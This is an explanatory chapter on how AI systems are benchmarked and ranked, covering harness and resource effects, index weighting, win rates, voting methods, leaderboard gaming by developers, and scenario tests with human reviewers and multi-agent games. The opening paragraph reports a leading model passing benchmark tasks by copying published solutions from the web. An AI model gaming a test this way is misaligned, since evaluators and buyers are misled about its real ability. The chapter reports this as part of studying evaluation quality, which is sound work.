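*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that developers use to compare AI models. In 141 of the 480, the main fault was that the hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. Internet access could also let a model pass without solving the task itself. One leading model passed 351 tasks by copying solutions from the site where they were published, and it passed only 237 of those tasks after the evaluators blocked the site. The scores would still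 have been wrong if every model had been given the same faulty tasks and the same internet access.

### Tools, time and computing power

The conditions for evaluating an AI system can include its prompt, tools, time limit and computing budget. They can also include the harness, or scaffold, the software that gives a model its information, carries out its tool calls and controls when to retry or stop.

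In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic changed only the available computing resources, in six steps from the benchmark's recommended amount to no limit, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but didn't clearly raise the score, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the model use methods that needed more memory, so the score rose by almost 4 points even though failures fell by only 1.6. In one statistics task, some models first install a large collection of standard packages, which uses up all the memory under a tight limit. Others write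 the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. Tightening the limit therefore favours economical models over those that make good use of plentiful resources, and loosening it does the reverse.

Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, an older set of programming tasks, where five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless they know the conditions matched. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0 high enough that the limits rarely affect the score. They also require new runs whenever the agents' conditions change.

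The harness can have a larger effect. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two attempts at each task. The minimal harness could not recover from errors, the improved one retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
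|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranks first in one column. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness often matters more than the model, but their design favours that result because they picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Some of the changes in ranking could also be due to chance. For example, Kimi's lead in the middle column is half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

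Other experiments found scaffold effects of very different sizes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14. The scaffold on which Claude did worst also had different web tools from the other two, so Starace had changed both the scaffold and the tools.

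Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of at most 8 points between three harnesses, most of which could be due to chance. But one harness used about 40 times as many tokens, the units of text that suppliers charge for, per solved task as another. Some of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness affected cost more than accuracy for models with public weights. A buyer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the harness's main effect.

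### Identical conditions or each subject's best

Testing models under identical conditions shows what caused a difference in their scores. In the results for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% in its maker's own harness and Kimi K3 scores 97.5% in a general-purpose one. Those two figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the models. Zhang and colleagues would rank models only if the evaluator uses one harness for all of them or tests every model in several. A shared harness also stops a developer from gaining an advantage by spending longer on the set-up.

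The argument for testing each subject under its own best conditions is that a shared set-up can suit one subject better than another. Forcing the ARM processor to run 56 threads would leave eight of its hardware threads idle, and a buyer would have no reason to run it that way. Developers also often get better results from their own models than outsiders do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 77.6% of SWE-bench Verified in an open harness and 80.9% in its developer's test. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues report 45.9% for the same model in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the spread among the six leading models in the standard harness, which was less than 5 points.

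However, the best conditions can be hard to find. Wang and colleagues varied the data for one weather program and found that the x86 processor usually ran fastest with 53 to 56 threads, but with 35 on one data set. If a supplier tries hundreds of settings and reports the highest score, that score is also partly due to luck.

The right choice depends on what the buyer is buying. If the agency wanted a model for its own software, it should test every candidate in that software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and agent software, which suits a buyer who will use the two together. The benefits agency is buying complete products, so each supplier's harness is part of the subject, while the claims, the case files and the time allowed per claim are conditions.

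The agency should therefore hold those conditions equal and let the suppliers choose the rest, as long as they fix their settings before seeing the test claims and include the running costs in their price. If B reaches 94% only by working through every claim ten times, its price of 3 million a year has to cover all ten attempts. The contract should also require the winning supplier to keep its settings. Otherwise, it could win with ten attempts per claim and then save money by making only one.

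## Rankings of AI systems and the preferences built into them

Testing every candidate under the same conditions makes their scores on that test comparable. But general-purpose AI models take dozens of tests, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each test counts, and that decision is a preference function even if it isn't called one.

Suppose a trade magazine ranks the agency's three systems, giving half the weight to accuracy and half to wrongful denials. On the original scales, C scores 100, B 58 and A 0, the reverse of the finance office's order. The ranking follows correctly from the magazine's weights, but it suits only readers who don't pay for the software, because price has no weight.

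### What one index counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes rankings that developers and business buyers watch closely, according to VentureBeat. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version on 27 October with these weights:

| Category | Test | Weight | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long business projects with many source files |
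| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across several office applications |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks carried out by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research workflows |
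| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not guessing |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions |

Each category gets a quarter of the weight, which sets rates of exchange between benchmarks even though it looks neutral. A model can gain one point on the index by improving 6.7 points on FrontierCode, 10 on Terminal-Bench or 20 on GDP.pdf. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that it guesses 59% of the time when it doesn't know the answer. Cutting that rate to zero would add only about 3 points to its index score, as much as a 20-point gain on FrontierCode. A benefits agency would probably want a different rate of exchange, because a confident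 wrong answer could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

The choice of scale also affects how much a result counts. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons, as in chess, and has no natural maximum or minimum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 133 rating points are worth one point on the index. If the scale ran from 1,000 to 2,000 instead, the same 133 points would be worth two, although the published weight would still be 15%. The agency had the same problem when System D stretched its cost scale.

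Part of that rating also depends on the preferences of other AI models. A panel of three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judges which of two submissions has the better analysis and the more professional presentation. Using three reduces the risk of a judge favouring its own model family, but human clients might still choose differently.

The index lets a model offset weak science scores with strong coding scores, but some of its tests are stricter. On AutomationBench, for example, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks any rule about what it must not do, however much of the task it completes.

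The index can't be the most useful comparison for every buyer. Artificial Analysis says it may not suit every use, but still calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka breaks the totals down by category. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, with scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. A buyer who gave knowledge work 70% of the weight and the other categories 10% each would score the model at about 35. Giving science the 70% instead would lower its score to about 18.

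Safety has no weight of its own in the Intelligence Index, though Artificial Analysis launched a separate Safety Index in December. The Intelligence Index is therefore a poor guide for regulators, who, according to Burden and colleagues, look for information on safety, ethics and legal compliance.

### A change of tests changes the order

Three versions of the index published in under eight weeks ranked the same two models in three different ways. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Three days later, it replaced one test and upgraded another, and the two models tied at 53. On 27 October, under the fifth version, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 was no longer in the top three.

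This happened because the fifth version dropped SciCode, a coding test on which Fable had been ahead, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra led. Astra also did better than Fable on the new Terminal-Bench tasks, by 59.1% to 52.0%.

The new tests may well be better. Models were already scoring near the maximum on some of the old ones, and Artificial Analysis had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches. But a buyer who saw Fable ranked first in September and outside the top three in October could easily think it had got worse.

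### When the buyer counts cost

Cost has no weight in the index. Artificial Analysis reports it separately, as a model's average cost per task in the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as first for intelligence and last of 73 on cost.

To combine the two, a buyer has to say what one more index point is worth on each task. If that value is $v$ dollars, the model's score is $s$ and its cost per task is $c$, then

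$$U = v s - c$$

The table applies this to five leading models at the settings named in the November results.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Rank at $8 a point | Rank at $2 a point | Rank at $0.50 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
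| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If an index point is worth $8 a task, the models rank in the same order as on the index, but at $2 the index leader comes last. Fable 5.2 beats Neon only if a point is worth more than about $5 a task, though the threshold could be anywhere from $4 to $6.70 because the scores are rounded. A buyer with 10,000 tasks a year would pay about $201,000 more for Fable than for Neon, for a gain of four points. The cost for Opus 5.5 dates from October, and Sol's is based on a statement that it costs about 15% as much as GPT-6 Astra.

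GPT-6.2 Astra, second on the index with 62, is missing from the table. It would take first place from Neon in the $2 column if it cost less than $8.44 a task. That seems likely, because its predecessor cost $6.24 a task and had a higher price per token.

For coding, a buyer choosing between Neon and its two Claude rivals hardly needs a formula. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives these results from a separate index of coding agents:

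| Model and its maker's software | Coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon ranks third overall, but on the coding index it matches both rivals at about half the cost or less. Its one-point lead is too small to matter, especially as each model ran in different software. The scores also change over time, so they should be reported with a date. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon 59 and Opus 5.5 62 on this index. By 18 November, their scores had fallen to 55 and 58. Someone who compared Neon's 59 with Carbon's October score would wrongly conclude that Neon, the newer model, was no better than Carbon.

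Users can also choose how much effort a model puts into a task, so one model can have several scores and costs. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the main index at low effort, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. At its second-highest setting, Neon scores about the same as Carbon for less than half the cost, so the last point Neon gains at its highest setting adds at least $2.50 to the cost of a task. A buyer who values a point at $2 a task would prefer the lower setting, but a ranking that shows only the highest settings leaves out this option.

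One good reason to leave cost out of the index is that buyers differ greatly in what they would pay for an extra point, and a fixed weight on cost would impose one tradeoff on all of them. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offers a tool that recommends models according to a user's own priorities for intelligence, speed and cost. This works for people who use the tool, but a headline that calls a model "number one" still reflects a ranking that gives cost no weight.

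### Letting users set the weights

Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky made this criticism in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), when the main leaderboards ranked language models almost entirely by accuracy. They treated the leaderboard and the person using a model as two consumers with different utility functions. An inefficient model uses up the user's money and time, but this doesn't reduce its value to the leaderboard. A small gain in accuracy can be useful to the user, but it has no value to the leaderboard unless it raises the model's rank. They called for leaderboards to report model size, energy use and speed, so that people could work out a model's value for themselves.

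Reporting costs has since become more common. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost and found that simple methods, such as retrying after a failure, could match the accuracy of elaborate coding agents for much less money. Artificial Analysis now draws similar charts for its index.

Dynaboard, which Zhiyi Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2021, measured accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and let users choose how much weight each received. By default, accuracy got half the weight and the other four shared the rest. To put the measures in one unit, Dynaboard used the models on the board to estimate an exchange rate between accuracy and each other measure. For each rate, it ranked the models by accuracy, calculated how much the other measure changed per point of accuracy between neighbouring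 models, and averaged the results.

For the agency's three systems, that method sets the price of a point of accuracy at 375,000. This is the average of 250,000 a point for moving from A to B, which costs 1 million more and adds four points, and 500,000 a point for moving from B to C, which costs another 1 million and adds two. If accuracy and cost get equal weights, and wrongful denials are left out, B ranks first with 86, followed by C with 85.3 and A with 84.7. But the finance office would pay only 167,000 for a point, and at that price A ranks first. The office could restore its own ranking by giving cost 2.25 times the weight of accuracy, but it would have to know that the adjustment was needed.

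Dynaboard's rate therefore reflects the trade-off between accuracy and other measures among the available models, not the trade-off the user would accept. Wolfert's z-scores have the same weakness, but Dynaboard lets the user correct for it. The consortium MLCommons later took over Dynabench, the platform that hosted Dynaboard.

Another approach is to publish a ranking for each kind of user. Artificial Analysis has indices for particular professions, with weights based on how often each capability appears in that profession's tasks. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. Readers can at least see whom the ranking is for. But frequency is a poor measure of importance when rare cases do the most harm. For example, the claimants care most about wrongful denials, which are rare.

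Mondal and Bhardwaj, who build on Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, allow a single score weighted for a particular stakeholder, but only as a last step in reporting, because they regard aggregation as "itself a form of concealment". This criticism of aggregation is fair when an advertisement gives only the rank, but too strong if the separate figures appear next to the total.

### Win rates

Tests use different units, so averaging raw scores can be meaningless. Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), avoided the problem by counting wins. A model's mean win rate is the share of other models that it beats on a test, averaged over the tests:

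$$w(m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats on test } t}{n-1}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tests and $n$ the number of models. This is the Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1, so it has the same weakness. Four of the October results from Artificial Analysis show how it works:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | 46% | 42% | Below both |
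| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% | 58% |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | Below both |
| CritPt, hard subset | 61% | 72% | 69% |
| Win rate without Sol | 50% | 50% | – |
| Win rate with Sol | 63% | 75% | 13% |

Opus and Astra each win two tests, so they tie. When Sol enters, Astra moves ahead by 12 points, although neither Opus nor Astra has changed, because Sol beats Opus at physics but never beats Astra. A developer could exploit this by entering extra models that beat a rival on some tests but never beat the developer's own best model.

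In 2025, HELM's designers changed the method. Their newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, averages scores after converting those from tests with unusual scales to a range from 0 to 1. On the four tests above, Astra averages 60.3 and Opus 58.5 whether or not Sol is included. The drawback is that somebody again has to decide what counts as 0 and 1 on each test.

### Treating tests as voters

Several researchers now treat ranking AI models as an election in which the models are candidates and each test is a voter that ranks them. Arrow's theorem then applies to any method that uses only these rankings.

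In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt measured a benchmark's diversity by how much its tests disagree about the order of the models, and its sensitivity by how far the final ranking moves after a change that ought to be irrelevant. For benchmarks that combine rankings, such a change might be adding other models. For benchmarks that combine scores, it might be squeezing the scores on one test closer together without changing their order. Across seven benchmarks that combined scores and eleven that combined rankings, the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive.

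If every test ranks the models in the same order, any reasonable method of combining the tests produces that order. If the tests disagree, the result depends on the size of the gaps between scores or on which other models are included. A single ranking is therefore least trustworthy when the tests cover the widest range of skills, as they do on an index meant to measure general intelligence. Benchmarks should still include diverse tests, because a buyer learns little more from ten tests that always agree than from one.

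Some of the disagreement between rankings may not reflect ability. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt trained every model on the same material for each test before testing it. The rankings then agreed much more across 24 benchmarks. Rankings made this way help someone choosing a model to train further, but not an agency that will use the model as sold.

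Marc Lanctot and colleagues looked for better voting rules in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). They favour maximal lotteries, a method that gives each model a probability of being drawn, chosen so that no rival would beat the drawn model more often than it lost. If one model beats every other on a majority of tests, it gets a probability of 1. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal majorities, each gets a third. If an exact copy of a model is added, the two share the original's probability, so a developer can't gain by entering many near duplicates.

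The result isn't a ranking, so it is less useful to anyone who wants to know the order of all the models. A later method by Lanctot and colleagues, Soft Condorcet Optimization (2024), does produce a ranking. It searches for ratings whose order contradicts as few of the individual comparisons as possible. A model that beats every other by a majority always gets the top rating, which Elo doesn't guarantee.

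Voting removes the need to put different tests on one scale, but it ignores the size of each win. Opus's one-point win over Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science counts as much as its eight-point loss to Sol on CritPt. Voting also doesn't remove the weights. An organiser who adds three more coding tests gives coding three more votes, much as splitting accuracy into two criteria shifted the agency's weights away from cost. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), by Siqi Liu and colleagues, including Lanctot, addresses part of this problem. It shows that repeating similar questions can distort Elo ratings, and proposes a method from game theory that exact repeats don't affect. The method doesn't determine whether coding should get a vote at all, because that depends on the buyer.

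### How developers respond

Developers care about these rankings. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" after a new Meta model ranked above all of Google's models on the Intelligence Index.

The best-known evidence that developers adapt comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been too high by about two standard deviations of the measurement error.

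Large companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with public weights together got less than 30%. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing increasing shares of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, did not improve, so the training seems to have taught it the site's questions and its users' preferences more than general ability.

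The site's organisers replied that they had published their policy on testing before release, that any developer could use such testing, and that it helps developers find out what people like. They also pointed out that a language model marks ArenaHard, so the improvement there might not carry over to human votes. They are right about ArenaHard. New votes after release will gradually remove any advantage due to luck, but not one that comes from choosing the version that best fits the voters' tastes.

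A cruder problem with Llama 4 was that Meta advertised second place for an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. When the organisers tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd. They said Meta had not followed their policy as they intended, and they tightened it. They had already begun to estimate how much a model gains from long answers and heavy formatting, and later removed that effect from the default ranking. Removing it is also a decision about preferences, because some visitors presumably like the formatting.

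Adapting to a measure does no harm when it measures what buyers want. California's road contractors finished sooner because the scoring rule rewarded speed, and drivers benefited. With AI models, the qualities most at risk are those the ranking leaves out. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a cost of $3.25 per task for the leader at the time, and the November leader cost $26.54. Longer and harder tasks explain some of the rise, so it doesn't prove that developers stopped caring about cost, but the index did not discourage them from spending more.

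Artificial Analysis has responded to gaming by using more tests whose questions or answers are private. Their share of the weight rose from 20% to 40% on 4 September, to 45% three days later and to 60% in October. Private tests are harder to train on, but outsiders also have more trouble finding mistakes in them, like the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so buyers have to trust the organisers more.

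The benefits agency loses little by keeping its 1,000 old claims private, because it is the only buyer that has to trust them. It should tell suppliers their total scores but not which claims they got wrong, limit each supplier to one attempt, and use different claims for the next tender.

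## How to judge a scenario with many subjects

The benefits agency's 1,000 old claims show how many mistakes each system makes when nobody checks its work. But in the office, caseworkers will review each recommendation before it takes effect, and how many mistakes they notice depends partly on which system made them.

Suppose most of System A's errors are obvious, such as a birth date in the wrong century, and the reviewers catch 70% of them. System C's errors come with plausible explanations, and the reviewers catch only 10%. These catch rates, like the rest of the purchase example, are hypothetical.

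| Per 1,000 cases | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the software makes | 100 | 40 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 70 | 4 |
| Errors left | 30 | 36 |

C makes far fewer mistakes than A, but the office that uses C makes more mistakes than the office that uses A. The office that uses C would make fewer if the reviewers caught more than 25% of C's errors.

### Letting the others respond

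Let $s$ be the subject, $r$ what everyone else does, and $V(s, r)$ the value of the result to some stakeholder. Single-subject evaluation picks one $r$ and compares $V(s, r)$ with $V(s', r)$. Scenario evaluation lets the others respond, so $r$ becomes $r(s)$, and the difference between the two arrangements has two parts:

$$V(s', r(s')) - V(s, r(s)) = \big[V(s', r(s)) - V(s, r(s))\big] + \big[V(s', r(s')) - V(s', r(s))\big]$$

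The first bracket is the effect of swapping the subject while everyone else behaves as before. The second is the effect of how the others respond. If the reviewers caught 70% of C's errors too, replacing A with C would cut uncaught errors from 30 to 12, a drop of 18. But they catch only 10% of C's errors, which leaves another 24 uncaught. The net result is 6 more uncaught errors.

Equal conditions don't remove the second bracket. The agency could give both systems the same reviewers, instructions and time per case, and the reviewers would still catch 70% of one system's errors and 10% of the other's. An evaluator who insisted on equal catch rates would be comparing A's office with a hypothetical one.

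Single-subject and whole-scenario evaluations agree when nobody behaves differently because of the swap, provided that the single-subject test used the others' real behaviour. They can also give the same ranking when people respond to the swap, if the response is too small to cancel the direct effect. For example, if the catch rate for C were 50%, its office would have 20 errors left and C would still win.

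### Drawing the boundary

A boundary around the software gives 100 errors versus 40, and one that includes the reviewers gives 30 versus 36. A wider boundary would also include the claimants, who appeal some of the mistakes that the reviewers miss. Claimants will mostly appeal when they get too little, so appeals would correct wrongful denials but leave most overpayments uncorrected.

The talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation* gives an example of what a narrow boundary misses. Someone in a part of London where tables are scarce asks an AI assistant to book many restaurants and then cancels all but one. This may do little harm if one person does it, but if everyone does, the restaurants have to charge for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone. The old arrangement worked only because making many bookings was a nuisance. A test of the assistant with one user would show that it works very well.

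The agency's appeals process could also depend on appeals being a nuisance to write. Few people will bother if an appeal takes an evening, but an AI assistant could write one in a minute. The talk suggests that such changes in behaviour take months or a few years, so a two-week pilot would not show them.

One workable rule for limiting the boundary is to include a party only if it would behave differently under A than under C and the difference could plausibly change the order. A landlord waiting for a claimant's rent stays outside under this rule, because the landlord does nothing that affects decisions on claims. The landlord is still a stakeholder, and the agency can count the late rent when it values the outcome.

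*Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* offers a way to look for responses before testing anything, and it takes fairly little effort. Experts list the actors, what each one wants and fears, and what each could do, then work backwards from the ranked end states to find each actor's best choice. They don't need exact payoffs or probabilities. The analysis also separates the most rational path from the most likely one, which is sensible because people don't always do what is best for them. However, it can include only the reactions that someone thinks of.

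### Simplifying the real setting

The agency can't run a whole benefits system twice, once with each supplier, so it needs a simplified version. Zhan and colleagues first imagine a "perfect" evaluation model of the real setting. This model leaves out unrelated tasks. For the remaining tasks, it includes every case that occurs in reality and others that could occur, and the evaluator can change any condition. It would cost far too much to run, so they then derive a "pragmatic" model by sampling the cases and dropping variables that have little effect.

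If $M_p$ is the perfect model and $M_g$ the pragmatic one, the evaluator's problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \text{cost}(M_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{disc}(M_g, M_p) < \epsilon$$

where disc is the discrepancy between their results and $\epsilon$ is the largest discrepancy the stakeholders can tolerate. The more harm a wrong conclusion could do, the smaller $\epsilon$ should be. For the agency, the two offices differ by only 6 errors per 1,000 cases, so a model whose results could be off by 10 is no use for choosing between them. The obvious difficulty is that nobody can run the perfect model to find the discrepancy. The agency would have to compare its simple model with a somewhat richer one on a few cases and hope that the remaining discrepancy is small.

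Dropping variables with little effect is riskier when subjects interact. In a test that marks answers against a key, the plausibility of a wrong answer doesn't affect the result. An evaluator would reasonably drop plausibility from the model, but the choice between A and C depends on it once reviewers are present. The evaluator should therefore add the other subjects before looking for negligible variables.

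The theory also differs on this point from scenario evaluation as defined here. Zhan and colleagues want the chain of models to preserve the measured effect of one subject, so connections between subjects are an obstacle. The agency is judging those connections too, because the office's decisions affect claimants no matter who made the mistakes.

### Choosing the other subjects

When a test includes other subjects, someone has to choose them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for software agents that learn by trial and error in simple game worlds. The agents under test, called the "focal population", can train in the world without limit, but the test adds a "background population" of agents they have never met.

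To explain why this is needed, the researchers give the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Their tests cover both cases, and a third in which every player is a copy of the same agent.

| Mode | Who is there | What it tests | Equivalent for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Mostly background agents | Whether newcomers fit in with existing habits | One office tries C |
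| Resident | Mostly focal agents | Whether the group copes with a few outsiders | Most offices use C |
| Universalization | Copies of one focal agent | What happens if everyone behaves like that | Every office uses C |

A successful pilot in one office is evidence only about the first row. The restaurant bookings would pass a visitor test but fail a universalization test, and some of the agents did the same. In a game where two chemical cycles had to keep running, one type of agent scored well with the partners it had trained with but badly in a group of its own copies, because individual agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

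*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios. It also lets players have different roles, which any model of an office with software, reviewers and claimants would need.

Later, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had teams of five language-model agents play two games whose detailed rules they had to discover. In one game, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it. In the other, a picked apple grows back only if others remain nearby, so a greedy team soon strips the orchard.

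When all five agents were copies of one model, Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In the orchard it averaged 13.5 points per agent, and the next best, GPT-6 Sol, averaged 10.2. The researchers then put five different models in one team. In the river game, Opus kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it scored far less than it had among copies of itself. The models that cleaned least gained most from the change. In the orchard, Opus lost its lead. It had learned to leave apples to regrow, but the others ate them. Opus wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others", and it started eating fast too.

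The researchers ran each game with only three sets of hidden rules, so small differences between models mean little. The large differences are good evidence that a model's score depends on the other agents in the game. Opus is best at managing an orchard only if the buyer can also choose the other four agents, and a buyer who saw only the results for teams of copies would miss this condition.

The agency should therefore try several kinds of reviewer. These catch rates are also invented:

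| Reviewers | Share of A's errors caught | Share of C's errors caught | Errors left with A | Errors left with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 | 40 |
| Rushed | 50% | 5% | 50 | 38 |
| Usual | 70% | 10% | 30 | 36 |
| Specialist | 80% | 60% | 20 | 16 |

A is best only with the usual reviewers. If half the cases went to rushed reviewers and half to the usual ones, C would leave 37 errors and A would leave 40. The agency therefore has to know how busy its offices are and whether the finance office plans to cut review time after the purchase.

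### Whose outcome counts

Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the focal players. Leibo and colleagues exclude the background players' returns, so the score still judges a subject among other players, not the whole scenario. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the total return of all players would not work as a score across the whole collection, because it is always zero in games where one player's gain is another's loss. Both papers recommend measuring the background players' returns separately when someone wants to use the agents in practice, since harm to those players may indicate harm to people.

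Which of two systems does better can depend on whose scores are counted. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's reward instead of their own. Overall, these "prosocial" agents scored lower than the selfish versions, partly because they had learned only to cooperate and others could exploit them. But the background players did better on average with the prosocial agents. In one game the background players gained a great deal, though their rewards were slightly less equal because not all of them could find a generous partner.

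Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, ran a contest in which language agents haggled over fruit, organised a strike or agreed on a pub. They based an agent's score on how many of those present acted cooperatively, which avoided comparing one player's welfare with another's. This method is convenient, but it relies on the designers' judgement about what counts as cooperation. For example, a merchant who accepts every price in the haggling game might look very cooperative even while going broke.

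The agency can't avoid the comparison, but it can value the joint outcome separately for each group. A's errors include 8 wrongful denials and C's include 2. If the reviewers catch these as often as other errors, 2.4 remain with A and 1.8 with C. With the usual reviewers, the groups' original scales and weights give these results:

| Group | Software alone | Software with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
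| Finance office | A leads by 20 | A leads by 62 |
| Caseworkers | C leads by 60 | A leads by 24 |
| Claimants | C leads by 80 | A leads by 5 |

All three groups now prefer A to C, although their preference functions haven't changed. The claimants' preference is the least secure. If the reviewers caught fewer than about 65% of A's wrongful denials, the claimants would prefer C again, even with the same total number of errors. The calculation also leaves out the extra work of correcting mistakes (70 per 1,000 cases with A, compared with 4 with C), which the caseworkers may mind. System B would need its own trial, because nobody knows how many of its errors the reviewers would catch.

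### Dividing the credit

The agency's managers may want to know how much of a good result is due to the software and how much to the staff. The simplest method is to remove one subject at a time and see how much worse the result gets.

Another is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine the subjects arriving one by one, and credit each with the improvement it makes on arrival. Since the order of arrival affects the credit, take the average over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the result that a group $S$ achieves, then among $n$ subjects the share of subject $i$ is

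$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{those before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\big]$$

Suppose, as before, that caseworkers without software get 92% of cases right. The results, in correct decisions per 1,000 cases, are:

| | Office with A | Office with C |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 960 |
| Caseworkers alone | 920 | 920 |
| Both together | 970 | 964 |
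| Loss if the software goes | 50 | 44 |
| Loss if the caseworkers go | 70 | 4 |
| Shapley value of the software | 475 | 502 |
| Shapley value of the caseworkers | 495 | 462 |

In the first column, A gets 900 if it arrives first and 50 if it arrives second, and the average is 475.

Unlike losses from removal, Shapley values always add up to the total, which is useful for sharing out a bonus. In the office with A, the losses from removal come to only 120 out of 970, because either the software or the caseworkers could have correctly decided most cases alone.

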